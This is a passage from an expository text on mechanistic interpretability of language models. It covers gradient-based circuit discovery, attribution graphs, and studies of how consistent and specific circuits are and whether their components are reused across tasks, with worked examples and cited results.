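2. **Run both prompts.** For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, save the output of $u$ in the clean run, $z_u$, and in the corrupted run, $z'_u$.
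3. **Estimate the effect of the change.** Let $x$ be the token vectors of the clean prompt and $x'$ those of the corrupted prompt. The score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $\nabla_v L$ measures how the loss changes with the input of $v$, and the sum runs over $m$ blends of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$.

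4. **Choose the connections.** Average the scores over the dataset and keep the connections with large absolute scores, including those that lower performance. Delete any component that has lost all its inputs or all its outputs.
5. **Test the circuit.** Run the clean prompts with corrupted activations on every connection outside the circuit, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

The original method uses only the gradient at the clean prompt, without blending. This fails when the effect of a connection has levelled off. Suppose a connection carries the value 5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the logit difference rises by 1 per unit until the value reaches 2.5, then stays flat. Corrupting the connection lowers the logit difference by 2.5. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so the original method gives a score of (0 − 5) × 0 = 0 and discards an important connection.

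If the value rises evenly as the prompts blend, it is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the five steps. The gradients of the loss at these steps are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average to −0.4. The score is (0 − 5) × (−0.4) = 2, close to the true effect of 2.5. The score is positive because corrupting the connection would increase the loss.

For the final test, let $b$ be the full model's performance on the clean prompts, $b'$ its performance on the corrupted prompts, and $c$ the performance of the isolated circuit. Faithfulness is

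$$\frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit that reaches 3.4 scores 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that scored at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the connections.

They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, the original method's circuit had no faithfulness until it included 1,000 connections. The method had missed the link from the token vectors to the first MLP block, and many of the heads it chose had no inputs, so the last part of step 4 deleted them. At 100 and 200 connections, this left the circuits empty. The integrated version avoided this problem and matched or beat the original on all six tasks.

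On the name task, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, whereas circuits from actual patching quickly exceeded 0.8. The gradient methods can therefore propose a circuit quickly, but researchers still have to run it to check that it behaves like the model. Comparing it with a circuit found by hand is not enough, because the original method's circuits often shared most of their components with such circuits and still behaved differently from the model.

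### Does every example of a task use the same mechanism?

Step 4 averages over the whole dataset, which makes sense only if the model handles every example in roughly the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

They began with datasets that violate it. One dataset combined addition problems with entity-binding problems, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the circuit for each task failed on the other task's examples, but a single circuit found on the mixed dataset worked on both.

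| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The method had mostly combined the two single-task circuits, and the faithfulness score did not show this.

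A dataset for one task could hide the same problem. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule for the right answer. For example, some variants of the name task had three people, and others used single letters as names. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit from one was as faithful on the other as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

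Across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 comparisons, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For the name task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. In one large failure, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might overlap. Some failures to transfer may come from the search method, since Hanna and colleagues showed that gradient scores can miss important connections. Even so, the results weaken the claim that the 2022 circuit is the only mechanism for indirect object identification. Rai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues that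 found multiple circuits for this task.

One proposed method sorts the examples before searching for circuits. It records which connections matter for each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and finds a separate circuit for each group. It separated different tasks perfectly. It also put most examples of a task's two variants into different groups in the seven clearest cases, and in four of those the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. In the other 129 cases, it did not consistently reveal more structure than splitting the examples at random.

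The groups are therefore hypotheses about which examples share a mechanism. A researcher must choose how many groups to make, and for the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues set this to the known number of variants. The researcher must also work out what the examples in each group have in common.

### Tracing features on a single prompt

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, so they don't require averaging over examples. They also replace whole heads and MLP blocks with smaller units that people can often label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build them.

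The first step is to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the network for having many features active at once, which encourages each feature to respond to something specific. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

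Substituting these features for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the missing part of each MLP output as an "error node" and freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the original output on that prompt, but this does not prove that it computes the output in the same way.

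With attention frozen, the direct effects between features are linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. The input to feature $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. With invented numbers, a Texas feature with activation 4 and connection strength 0.5 would contribute 2 to an "Austin" feature. If a capital feature contributed 1.5 and a Dallas feature 0.5, the total input would be 4, and half of it would come from Texas.

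Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning the nodes with little influence on the answer typically removes about nine tenths of all nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

The graph records what attention heads copy from one position to another but not why they attend there. It would therefore have missed a central part of the name circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads redirect attention. A later extension by OpenMOSS adds nodes for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

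### The Dallas graph

The Dallas graph from Lindsey and colleagues has two branches, Dallas → Texas and "capital" → "say a capital", which meet at "say Austin". It also has the shortcut that bypasses Texas. The researchers tested the branches by forcing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku to negative values.

| Group they inhibited | Effect inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
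| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes | Capitals of other states |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, Texas barely changes | Not described here |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin" weakens | Words that are not capitals |

The two branches can therefore change separately. Effects on internal features are weaker evidence than effects on the answer, because the intervention method guarantees some of the internal effects. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's outputs.

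The California swap used features from the graph of a matching prompt about Oakland. The researchers also tried replacements that were not American states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. The mechanism that completes the Dallas prompt may therefore work better for states than for other places with capitals.

### What the graph and the two-step account each leave out

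The two-step account of the Dallas prompt and the graph agree that Texas helps to produce the answer, but they contain different information.

| | Two-step account | Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Role of "capital" | An operation that takes Texas as its input | A separate branch that promotes capitals and meets Texas at "say Austin" |
| Direct path from Dallas to Austin | Missing | Included |
| Size of each contribution | Missing | A weight on every edge |
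| Unexplained part of the computation | Missing | Error nodes |
| Prediction for another city | The same two steps | Missing, since each prompt needs its own graph |

The most interesting difference between the two-step account and the graph is the role of "capital". In the two-step account, the model looks up the capital of Texas. In the graph, the model seems more to be looking for an answer that is both a capital and related to Texas. Both descriptions predict "Sacramento" after the California swap, so the swap can't be used to choose between them.

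The explanation "it adds the two numbers" is correct for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "36+59=", but it omits how the model computes the sum. In the graph, one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. The short explanation gives no reason to expect such an error. The graph doesn't predict errors precisely either. The 8 in 98 is what two numbers ending in 9 would give, but inhibiting the features for 9 produced 91, not the 92 that two numbers ending in 6 would give.

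### How much of the explanation comes from people

After pruning, an attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People turn it into a diagram with a few boxes by labelling the features and grouping those that play a similar role.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the first letter matters for the acronym. On another prompt, the differences between these features might matter, and the same grouping would hide them.

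Researchers tried to automate the grouping of features by clustering those with similar effects or connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Some groups include features that also respond to unrelated things. For example, one feature in the group for the basketball player Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

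How researchers choose the groups depends on the claim they want to illustrate, so a tidy diagram is not independent evidence for that claim. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which prevented them from adjusting the groups to fit the results. However, another researcher could still have chosen different groups that passed the same tests.

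Labels for whole heads also need care. Researchers associate induction heads with continuing repeated sequences, but in the name circuit they mainly pass the position of the first "John" to later heads. The label would have suggested the wrong function, and Wang and colleagues found the actual one only by patching.

Language models could take over some of this work, but famous circuits are a poor test of whether they can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main head classes of the name circuit and refers to the published work. The answer credits the circuit to Anthropic, although most of its discoverers worked at Redwood Research. It also says the S-inhibition heads suppress the logit of the subject's name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers' attention. A model can evidently recall much of a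 known explanation, and make plausible mistakes, without analysing any activations.

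## Do different tasks use the same components?

Wang and colleagues needed many rounds of patching to explain how one small model chooses between two names. If a model used different components for every task, researchers would have to repeat this work for each one, and the resulting collection of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model itself. Tasks might instead share components with general functions, such as finding a repeated word or copying the word at a particular position. Researchers could then work out each function once and recognise it wherever it recurs.

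### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

The most common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one circuit has four heads, another has six, and they share two, there are eight different heads in total and the index is 2/8 = 0.25. A circuit of five heads that lies entirely inside a circuit of 20 also scores 5/20 = 0.25. Dividing the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller circuit instead distinguishes the two pairs, giving 2/4 = 0.5 for the first and 5/5 = 1 for the second.

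The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the circuits. Two random circuits would have an index of about 0.05 if each contained 10% of the model's units, and 0.25 if each contained 40%. *Translation Heads* (2026) compares the 5% of heads that matter most for the language of a translation with the 5% that matter most for its meaning. The index is typically below 0.2, so the two sets are mostly separate, although random sets of that size would have an index of only about 0.03. At an index of 0.2, a third of the heads in each set also belong to the other.

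These estimates assume that every unit is equally likely to be in a circuit, but important heads may cluster in certain layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore also compares the observed overlap with the overlap obtained by shuffling heads at random within each layer.

Because of noise, two samples of the same task can produce different circuits, so incomplete overlap between tasks does not by itself show that they use separate mechanisms. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that any two of its text-rating tasks shared about half or more of their components in Gemma-3-12B. Circuits from two halves of a single task's data overlapped at least as much.

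### The name circuit on a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task with the Colored Objects task. A typical Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, after confirming that it has essentially the same circuit for the name task.

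Path patching suggested that GPT-2 medium finds the colour in three steps.

1. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question repeats an earlier word.
2. Content gatherer heads carry information about the pencil to the final position.
3. Mover heads attend to the three colours and copy the one they attend to most.

The circuits for the name and colour tasks both detect a repeated word and copy an answer, mostly with the same heads. They differ in the middle step, where the name circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads' attention away from one name, while the colour circuit uses content gatherer heads to steer it towards one colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy on the colour task fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three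 random heads from those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) are in both. Four appear only in the name circuit (three inhibition heads and a negative mover head) and three only in the Colored Objects circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads.

The model always named one of the three colours, but was right only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours, which is how the name circuit would use them.

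| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment introduced no new mistakes, but it is not a practical repair because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The gain from the negative mover head is unsurprising, because this head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

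The inhibition heads provide better evidence of reuse. After the adjustment, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer's lead. Inhibition heads affect mover heads in the same way in the name task, so this interaction carries over between tasks with different words and sentence structures.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 medium fails to use this interaction on its own because information about the right object arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

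### Less similar tasks and larger models

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task, so the 78% overlap is not an estimate for any two tasks picked arbitrarily. For comparison, they traced circuits for two less similar tasks. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In World Capitals, it must complete sentences such as "The capital of France is".

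| Task | Circuit | Components shared with Colored Objects | Heads shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 9 heads, 9 MLP blocks | 4 of 18 (22%) | 4 of 9 |
| World Capitals | 7 heads, 9 MLP blocks | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 7 |

These percentages are shares of each task's own circuit. By the same measure, the Colored Objects circuit shares 25 of its 28 heads, or 89%, with the name circuit. But the searches on those two tasks covered only attention heads, so this comparison excludes MLP blocks. When only heads are counted, the overlap with the less similar tasks is considerably higher.

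World Capitals and Colored Objects share four heads, all of them mover heads. In Colored Objects, these heads copy a word from the prompt. In World Capitals, the answer "Paris" isn't in the prompt, so the heads attend to "France" and extract the capital from its vector, after MLP blocks have added information to it.

The same heads were less likely to recur across tasks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effects on the answer in each task, the name task and Colored Objects. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten from the name task in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover heads on Colored Objects, and a fifth behaved as a negative mover head on both. A larger model has more heads that can perform a given operation, so the operation can recur even when the most important heads change.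 This is compatible with a modular explanation, but a library that lists particular heads would not show that the tasks share an operation.

### Merging circuits for string operations

If circuits contain reusable parts, combining two circuits might produce an ability that neither has alone. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this in a 58-million-parameter transformer that they trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Six of the operations change a single string.

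| Operation | Result for "A B C D" |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four join two strings or remove one of them. To find each circuit, Mondorf and colleagues pruned the model with adjustable gates, much as Huang and colleagues later did. Each dimension of the attention and MLP outputs had its own gate. A closed gate replaces the activation with its average for that task.

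Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Chance could explain some of the overlap between large circuits, since the largest contains 39% of the units. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift had higher indices, between 0.36 and 0.42, but they performed worse on other tasks than most circuits did. So circuits can share many units without being interchangeable.

The copy circuit fits the idea of a library better. It is the smallest of the ten circuits and lies largely inside the others. The repeat circuit can copy a string with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit cannot repeat one, as one would expect if repeating involves copying.

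Tasks can also appear to share more components than they do when their correct outputs are similar. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swap task because most symbols stay in place. Its faithfulness was 0.01 at the positions where the two tasks' correct outputs differ.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every unit that belonged to either one. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit alone and of their union.

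| Circuits merged | Task | Each circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6%, 0% | 78% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27%, 12% | 56% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7%, 0% | 33% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90%, 0% | 80% |
| Reverse and echo | Echo | 0%, 93% | 6% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0%, 86% | 0% |

To echo a string, the model must continue past its end, as in repeat, and write the last symbol next, which is where reverse begins. The union of the two circuits may combine these abilities, but the accuracy figures in the first row don't show how it produces the answer. The full model echoes strings almost perfectly, and a union restores more of that model than either circuit does. Some of the union's gain on echo could therefore come from restoring units that echo needs, whatever they do in repeat and reverse.

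The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a simple software library, where adding a function normally leaves the others working. The union of reverse and echo contains the entire echo circuit, yet it can barely echo. The added units can interfere, and the units outside the union also change because their averages come from the first circuit's task. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that merging moves the activations towards a state that suits a different task and makes the model worse at the original ones. Their model is far smaller and more specialised than a general language model.

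### Heads that name the task

The same task can also be posed as an instruction, such as one asking for "the capital city of Japan", or through examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". As described earlier, the heads that produce function vectors mostly differ between these two styles. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found another group of heads that the two styles largely share.

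Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For both prompts about Japan, the output of head 25 in layer 16 decodes to words such as "cities" and "towns", although the prompt with examples contains no such word. They call heads like this lexical task heads, because their outputs decode to words that describe the task. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten decoded tokens is on a list of words for that task. It qualifies for a style of prompt if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

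Across 17 tasks, the two styles shared an average of 73% of these heads on prompts that the model answered correctly. To test whether the heads had the same function in both styles, Yang and colleagues averaged their outputs over prompts in one style and patched the averages into bare prompts such as "Japan:". When they scaled the averages up, accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever style they came from. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. The patches recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads are sometimes only a small part of the mechanism.

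The strength of these heads helps explain why a model can do a task with one prompt but not with another. When the model answered a prompt correctly, more of these heads were active and their outputs were larger. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy also rose with the number or strength of these heads as the prompt included more examples.

These correlations may simply reflect easier prompts activating the heads more strongly. To test this, Yang and colleagues took prompts the model had answered wrongly and replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from successful prompts, again scaled up. This corrected some of the answers. It also increased the number of later "retrieval heads", whose outputs decode to an answer such as "Tokyo", that produced the right answer.

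A prompt can fail because it activates heads for the wrong task. Yang and colleagues gave the model examples such as "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked it to complete "Bluesmobile:". They wanted the producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". The Hwasong-6 example is ambiguous because North Korea could be either the missile's producer or its country. Ambiguous examples like this one weakened the heads for "producer" and strengthened those for "country".

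Unrelated tasks often use different lexical task heads, but similar tasks share many. A shared head can produce different outputs in different tasks. Head 25 in layer 16, for example, decodes to "cities" when the task is to name a capital and to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. It could be performing one general operation, such as indicating the kind of answer required, or a different operation in each task.

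### A vocabulary of modules

*Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents ModCirc, a method meant to build the hoped-for library automatically. ModCirc produces a vocabulary of "modular circuits", small groups of connected units with written descriptions.

1. Turn every task into multiple-choice questions, so that each answer is one token.
2. Estimate the effect of each attention head and MLP neuron with integrated gradients, and keep the ten strongest units in every layer as the task's circuit.
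3. Intersect the circuits of every pair of tasks. This leaves the parts that at least two tasks share.
4. Divide these parts into modules. A second neural network learns to choose divisions in which the units of a module are close together and behave similarly, and connected modules carry information about each other.
5. Show a language model the texts and tokens on which each module is most active, and ask it to describe the module's function.

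He et al. built a vocabulary of modules from four medical tasks in an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on four others. The vocabulary scored between 0.32 and 0.37 for reusability, based on how often modules appear in the circuits of different tasks. Simpler ways of choosing modules scored at most 0.21.

A useful library also needs modules that keep the same function across tasks. He et al. measured this with a consistency score, the largest share of tasks for which a module's descriptions mean the same thing. ModCirc's modules scored between 0.26 and 0.40, while randomly chosen modules scored between 0.26 and 0.37. ModCirc's modules therefore recur more often than random ones, but there is hardly any evidence that they keep their function better.

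To test coverage of known circuits, He and colleagues built a second vocabulary for GPT-2 small from four ordinary language tasks, such as classifying news articles. It contained 23 of the 25 components they counted in the name circuit and seven of the eight in a circuit for writing acronyms. These figures don't account for any extra components in the vocabulary. ModCirc's descriptions of modules are also vague. It labels a module containing name mover and S-inhibition heads "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", which would fit many other mechanisms and doesn't explain how the model chooses a name.

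The main practical argument for a vocabulary of modules is that it would reduce the work of interpreting circuits. Interpreting 100 circuits with 25 units each would take 2,500 separate interpretations. If 50 modules covered them all, researchers would need only 50 descriptions. They would still have to build the vocabulary, find a circuit for every new task and interpret whatever the modules didn't cover. He et al. argue that reuse reduces the work but do not measure by how much. If a module's function changes between tasks, researchers would also have to check its description for each task, which would offset much of the reduction.

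### A shared algorithm or a common requirement?

Two tasks can share components and still compute their answers differently, just as many programs call the same function to print results they calculate in different ways. Almost any task requires a language model to bring information to the final position and raise the score of a token. The mover heads that World Capitals shares with Colored Objects may meet this common requirement, even though one task requires recalling a fact and the other requires choosing from a list.

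Recent evidence of reuse is open to the same doubt. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols in different proportions and measured how the proportions changed its preference between "yes" and "no". They selected eight heads that carried this effect, then ablated them on a different task, in which the model reads 16 reports and decides which of two states more of them support, such as whether an item is open or closed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers.

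The heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or they might help the model choose between "yes" and "no", since both tasks end in that choice. In further tests, heads that Li and colleagues selected for one order of the symbols sometimes failed to reproduce the effect in another order, which gives some reason to doubt that the model has one general operation for weighing evidence.

A stricter test compares what a shared head writes into the residual stream in each task. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* looks for heads that take part in both lying and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). It counts a head as shared only if, among other conditions, it is important in both tasks on unrelated content and writes in similar directions in both.

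This criterion would rule out some accidental overlaps, but it could also reject a general operation whose output depends on the task. For example, a head that indicates the kind of answer required should write "cities" in one task and "companies" in another. Researchers then have to test whether changing the head's input or output has the effect expected from the proposed operation in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues came closest to such a test when they adjusted the inhibition heads in Colored Objects, because they could predict from the name task how the mover heads would respond.

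## What can a circuit not explain when its components are shared?

A necessity test on a single task can't show whether a component serves that task specifically or is needed for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore ablated each task's circuit and measured how much performance fell on other tasks as well.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They tested two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

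For each task, they scored every unit on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each example $i$ as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

In Llama 3.2 3B, each example's circuit has 70 components. If 62 of them belong to the task's circuit, that example's consistency is 62/70, or 88.6%. If each circuit were a random tenth of the model, hardly any component would appear in half of the circuits, and consistency would be near zero.

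Specificity compares accuracy drops. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop on task $A$ when the researcher sets the activations of task $B$'s circuit to zero. The specificity gap of task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

In a hypothetical example, ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 88 percentage points. Ablating each of the five circuits for other tasks instead lowers it by 80, 90, 85, 88 and 87 points, an average of 86, which is only 2 points less. The addition circuit is necessary for addition, but so are the circuits for the other tasks.

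Li and Subramani scored the units with Hanna and colleagues' integrated-gradients method and with relevance patching. Both methods multiply a change in activation by a gradient, but relevance patching calculates the gradient as if the attention weights and the normalisation were constants.

| Unit | Scoring method | Median consistency | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
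| Component | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neuron | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neuron | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

### Why the component circuits are not specific

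Ablating a component circuit found with integrated gradients removed, on average, 56% more of the models' original accuracy than ablating random components of the same number and type. The damage therefore depends on which components are removed, not only on how many. However, the chosen components matter for nearly everything the models do.

In the Gemma models, circuits are so large that overlap is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a typical 24-component circuit selected with integrated gradients includes at least 20 of the MLP blocks. Any two such circuits therefore share at least 14 blocks. The Llama and Qwen circuits had more room to differ, and two circuits typically shared just under half of their combined components. Yet their specificity gaps were also small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

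The larger average gap under relevance patching comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

A gap near zero could also arise because ablating either circuit reduces the model to guessing, so that accuracy can't show any further difference between them. Li and Subramani's next test is less exposed to this problem because it ablates smaller sets of components. They split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the components exclusive to one task generally hurt the other tasks about as much as it hurt that task, or more.

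Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. So a component circuit can contain parts that matter mainly for one task, even if the whole circuit is not specific to that task.

High consistency is also weaker evidence for a task mechanism than it seems, because the same components can apparently recur across examples of a task that the model can't yet do. Li and Subramani followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through training, using a stricter threshold that counted only components found in 95% of examples. Consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks, and then declined.

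### Why the neuron circuits are not consistent

Neurons are specific on average, but the name task is again an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. An experiment with sparse features (directions that a separately trained dictionary picks out) suggests why.

In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half of the name-task examples. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani instead removed each example's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

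If a model applies one operation to different names, we would expect low consistency in the features it uses across sentences. For example, "copy the name that is not repeated" has to involve features for Mary in one sentence and Frodo in another. A test that looks for the same features in both sentences would discard the features for the names and keep those for the wording.

Across all six tasks, the sparse features behaved much like neurons. Their mean consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. For components, consistency was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gaps, as a share of original accuracy, were 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits. Using a larger dictionary on three of the tasks did not raise consistency. These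 results come from one small model, so they are only preliminary evidence that finer units do not solve the problem of shared components.

### Seventeen components that every task uses

In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits found with integrated gradients for all six tasks had 17 components in common. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks serve general functions, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into useful representations, but they didn't analyse what the blocks do.

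The other three were attention heads, and they differ in how much their attention depends on the prompt.

- **Head 10 in layer 4** sends 76% of its attention to the marker that opens every text, which contains no information about the prompt.
- **Head 21 in layer 9** divides its attention between that marker and the body of the prompt. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.
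- **Head 18 in layer 15** sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. In addition, 34% goes to the digits. In the logic task, 47% goes to the words "true" and "false", and in the name task, 47% goes to the names.

Head 18 is the best candidate for a general operation, such as "attend to the words that the task is about". Attention patterns alone don't show what the head copies or how later layers use it, so this remains a hypothesis. Head 10 shows that a component can be part of every circuit without helping to explain how the model does any of the tasks.

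### The scoring method can matter more than the task

The two scoring methods often disagreed about which components mattered. Their component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Under integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A circuit could therefore overlap more with another task's circuit than with the one the other method found for the same task.

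Part of the reason is that integrated gradients favoured MLP blocks much more strongly, which made its circuits similar to one another. Smaller choices can also change a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) kept integrated gradients but combined scores across examples with a median instead of a sum, and patched in different activations. For the Greater-Than task in a Llama model, the overlap with a reference circuit fell to 0.086.

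*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) used ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer produced substantially different circuits. Circuits found with integrated gradients can also change substantially when the data is resampled. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a scoring method whose circuits were at least as stable, often more so, and no less faithful.

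Researchers can extract different circuits from a model even when it computes the answers in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They used the same task with groups of tokens that ranged from rare to common in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections. But the connections found for one group also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

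The tests could have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same tests showed that these circuits also differed in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to run circuits on each other's examples to learn whether their differences matter.

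### The same heads under different tasks

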